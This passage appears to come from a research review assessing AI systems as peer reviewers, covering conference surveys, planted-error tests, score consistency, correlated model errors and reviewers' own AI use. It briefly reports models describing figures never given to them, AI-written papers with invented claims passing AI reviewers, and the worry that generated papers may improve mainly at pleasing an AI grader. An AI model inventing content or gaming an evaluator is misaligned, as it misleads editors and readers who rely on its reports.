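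Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 survey responses, each about one human or AI review. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). They scored worse on dwelling on minor issues, making errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 49.4% thought the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI, so the survey measures how useful the reviews seemed, not how accurate they were.

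Biswas and colleagues also ran a second, more objective test. They had a language model plant 783 errors in published papers, one at a time, and checked whether the reviews mentioned them.

| Where the error was | Found with a single prompt | Found by the AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper sets up its problem) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
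| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Human reviewers may be far worse at finding inserted errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite a conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. But the errors were different, and a language model may more easily spot errors that another language model invented.

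The performance of AI reviewers depends heavily on the model and set-up. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one flaw in each of 200 articles from leading journals, and four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. On the original articles, the share of reviews recommending major revision or rejection ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. New human referees would probably ask for changes to published articles too, so harshness alone is weak evidence against a model, but a model that always gives the same verdict can't help choose between papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that models also described figures nobody had given them.

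### AI reviews against well-paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than human reviews on every measure they built. They used 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors send them to a journal. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the reviews they received from rapidPeer as high or very high.

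Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and GPT-5.5 compared its reviews with the 134 human ones. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review counted as the winner only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both orders. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the criterion. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

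Kim, Yoon and colleagues found lower correctness for the models than for the best referee on each paper, but their lowest-rated referees were wrong more often than any of the three models. King and Worthington compared a newer model with all the reviewers, good and bad, so both results could easily be right even though they seem to conflict.

The use of an AI judge is a bigger concern. Kim, Yoon and colleagues also built an automatic benchmark graded by a model. It rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's points as correct, significant and well supported, while the scientists had given that rating to 60.0% on largely the same papers. A judge that was equally generous to human and AI reviews would still rank them fairly, but nobody has shown that AI judges are. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test for a bias towards AI writing, and had three former journal editors judge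 ten of the pairs blind. Dolan reports that the editors also preferred the AI reviews in most cases. This blind test is the most convincing part of the study, though ten pairs is a small sample.

Winning this comparison also doesn't qualify a model to decide what gets published, because the service told its reviewers to help authors improve their drafts and not to concentrate on whether a paper met a journal's standard. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can help improve drafts but argues that judging whether a paper meets the standard still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts. King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI's advice led to better papers.

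### Predicting a committee's decision

Sakana AI's team built an Automated Reviewer to score the papers that The AI Scientist produces. A language model writes five reviews under the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair and decides whether to accept the paper. Yamada and colleagues tested it on ICLR papers whose decisions were public. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 69% for papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% for papers from 2025. The 2025 papers appeared after the model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised those decisions. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 also agreed with each other 66% of the time on this measure.

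However, the Automated Reviewer and the human committees made opposite kinds of mistakes.

| | Rejected a paper that the committee accepted | Accepted a paper that the committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 52% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers from 2025 | 17% | 52% |

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and its committee would accept 300. At these rates, using the Automated Reviewer as a first filter would remove 387 papers, including 51 that the committee would have accepted. This would save more than a third of the reading but lose about a sixth of the acceptable papers. Some organisers might consider that worthwhile, especially since a second human committee would have rejected about half of those 300 papers.

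Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that human reviewers' scores predicted acceptance decisions better than AI reviewers' scores. They used 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one human review and at least one review that a detector had classified as fully AI-generated. The average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, and guessing gives 0.5.

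This comparison is partly circular because the area chairs read the reviews before deciding. A score can predict a decision because the reviewer judged the paper well or because the chair followed the reviewer. If chairs ignored reviews that looked AI-generated, the AI scores would predict decisions badly even if the scores were excellent.

The human scores also had the advantage of more reviews per paper. AI-generated reviews made up 21% of the total, so if they were spread at random, these papers had about 2.5 human reviews and 1.4 AI reviews each. By a rough calculation, the extra reliability from having more reviews could alone account for a third of the gap. People also submitted the AI reviews under their own names, and some may have chosen the score themselves. The reviews did not come from a purpose-built system.

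Baumann and colleagues ran the AI reviewers from Agents4Science, using newer models, on 60 of the papers. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.15 with the human scores, but at 0.49 with each other. With only 60 papers, the true correlation with human scores could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.4. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers.

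A score is also less useful if it changes each time a model reviews the same paper. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study from 14 October 2026 that collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers. The headline is therefore wrong, since 56.5% is the share of papers whose scores did not change. Requiring ten identical scores is also a strict test. A model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would pass it for only about 54% of papers. GPT-6-Sol may therefore be fairly consistent, and human reviewers have rarely faced such a test. However, the test doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that gave every paper a 6 would pass it.

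### Eight reviewers with similar opinions

AI reviews are cheap enough for a conference to collect many and average them, but averaging improves them less than it improves human reviews. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) tested up to eight models on 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. Individual models agreed with human reviewers as well as other humans did, but the average of all eight was only as good as the average of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models tended to make the same errors.

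A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each AI reviewer is as accurate as one person, people's errors are independent, and the errors of any two AI reviewers have a correlation of $\rho$. Then $k$ AI reviewers are worth

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho}$$

people. Mueller's result for eight reviewers corresponds to a $\rho$ between 0.24 and 0.33. As $k$ grows, $n$ approaches $1/\rho$, so even a thousand AI reviewers would be worth only three or four people. This calculation is not Mueller's, and people's errors aren't fully independent either, so the limit is approximate.

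A conference paper now gets about three or four reviewers, so for scoring alone this is quite a good result. The written reviews are a bigger problem, because even together the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Mueller tried six remedies, such as using more varied models and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

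The *Nature*-family study has a similar result. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Both criticisms made essentially the same point in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3.4% of pairs from two people, and 5.1% of pairs from a person and a model. Replacing one of several human reviewers with a model would therefore reduce the variety of criticisms only a little, but replacing all of them would reduce it a lot. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83.0% of the things that the referees had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the same criticisms.

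Some of the sameness is repetition. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no phrase of this kind appeared in the human reviews of even 1% of papers. Changes in presentation alone can also sway AI reviewers. In *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, Ananya (2026) describes this as a general weakness of such tools.

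### Judging whether the work matters

In written comments on the AAAI pilot, people complained most often about the AI reviews' weak judgement of novelty, significance and impact. The system was also weaker on significance in the planted-error test, where it found 45% of significance errors, compared with 76% of correctness errors.

In a more direct test, Ideation Arena, Chen and colleagues had 14 models judge the same pairs of AI-generated proposals as the experts. On overall quality, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts 72.6% of the time and the other models between 59.5% and 68.8%, while guessing would give about 51%. All 14 agreed with the experts least on feasibility, where only three got above 60%. This weakness matters because some of the AI plans in the execution study could not be carried out as written.

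Chen and colleagues conclude that models can't yet stand in for experts. Someone could object that the experts agreed with one another only 56.8% of the time, which would make Gemini better than a person. But the two figures don't fit together. If two experts agree 56.8% of the time, then even a judge who always knew which proposal most experts preferred would agree with a single expert at most

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.568 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.68$$

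of the time. Gemini's 72.6% is above that ceiling, so the two figures probably cover different pairs or count ties differently. They can't settle whether models or people are better judges of ideas. The comparison between criteria is safer, because the same models judged every criterion in the same way.

Agreement with experts is also a limited goal, since a model that copied the 2024 reviewers perfectly would have overrated the AI ideas as they did. Models that predict which method will work avoid that problem by learning from results, but a method can work without being important. AI judges may also favour AI ideas, as they did in the test of research questions by Sinhahajari and colleagues.

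### How much of human review is still human

These comparisons treat human reviews as the standard, but many reviewers now use AI. ICML 2026 ran a randomised experiment with two sets of rules. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper.

In an anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) said they had used a language model anyway. Under the looser rules, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as drafting part of the review. Many blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. The true share could be higher, because Kim, Deng and colleagues had excluded reviewers already caught breaking the rules (about 1% to 2% of the total) and some respondents may have hidden their use even in an anonymous survey, although people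 who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't.

A commercial detector classified only 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. But detectors often flag text that a person wrote and a model only polished, so AI did not necessarily do the judging in the rest. The conference's own trap, which could catch only reviewers who had given the submitted file to a model, flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban.

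The choice of rules made almost no difference to the results. Among papers whose authors allowed either set of rules, 27.0% of those randomly placed under the ban were accepted, compared with 26.5% of the rest. When reviewers under both sets of rules scored the same paper, their scores differed by an average of 0.002 points on a six-point scale, and the true average difference was probably no more than 0.07 points in either direction.

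Using AI may still affect scores. According to the detector, the rules changed the share of human-written reviews by only 13 percentage points among randomly assigned reviewers. If only those reviews were affected, AI could have moved each of their scores by as much as half a point without the experiment detecting it. The experiment therefore shows that a ban changes little, but it does not show what would happen if reviewers actually stopped using AI.

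AI use may also be making human reviews more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) concludes that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content as well as wording. However, the measurements were made by a language model, and the analysis can't prove that AI use is the cause. AI-generated writing has increased in reviews at the journal *Organization Science*, whose AI task force reports in *More Versus Better* (2026) that such writing covers a narrower range of topics than human writing.

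Reviewers' use of language models makes recent human reviews a less reliable standard for judging AI reviewers. The two NeurIPS experiments took place before ChatGPT, so they measured agreement between people working without it. If a model's reviews closely match human reviews from 2026, this may be partly because other models helped write those reviews.

### Little evidence on AI-written papers

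Almost all these tests used human-written papers. The main exception, Ideation Arena, covers proposals rather than finished papers. Evidence on AI-written papers comes mostly from the AI conferences and from MLReplicate, where human experts found invented or unsupported claims in papers that AI reviewers had accepted.

AI reviewers that judge human-written papers well may do worse on papers with invented results or with code that tested something other than what the paper describes. An AI reviewer that reads only the text can't see such faults, and the Automated Reviewer's accuracy on ICLR decisions is weak evidence of how often it would notice them. Models also share errors, so a reviewer may overlook a flaw that the model that wrote the paper also missed.

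Developers already use AI reviewers to measure their own progress. Yamada and colleagues report that The AI Scientist's papers get better with each generation of models, and that the link between quality and release date is far too strong to be chance. But the quality scores come from the Automated Reviewer, so they could also rise if newer models had merely become better at writing what an AI reviewer rates highly. Better models probably do produce better papers, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the rise is due to that.

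In a direct test, experts would grade AI reviews of AI-written papers point by point, with access to the code and logs. In the *Nature*-family study, a scientist needed about 4.3 hours to grade all the reviews of one paper. At that rate, grading the reviews of 50 AI-written papers would take about 215 hours, roughly half the time that study took. Checking the code would take additional time.
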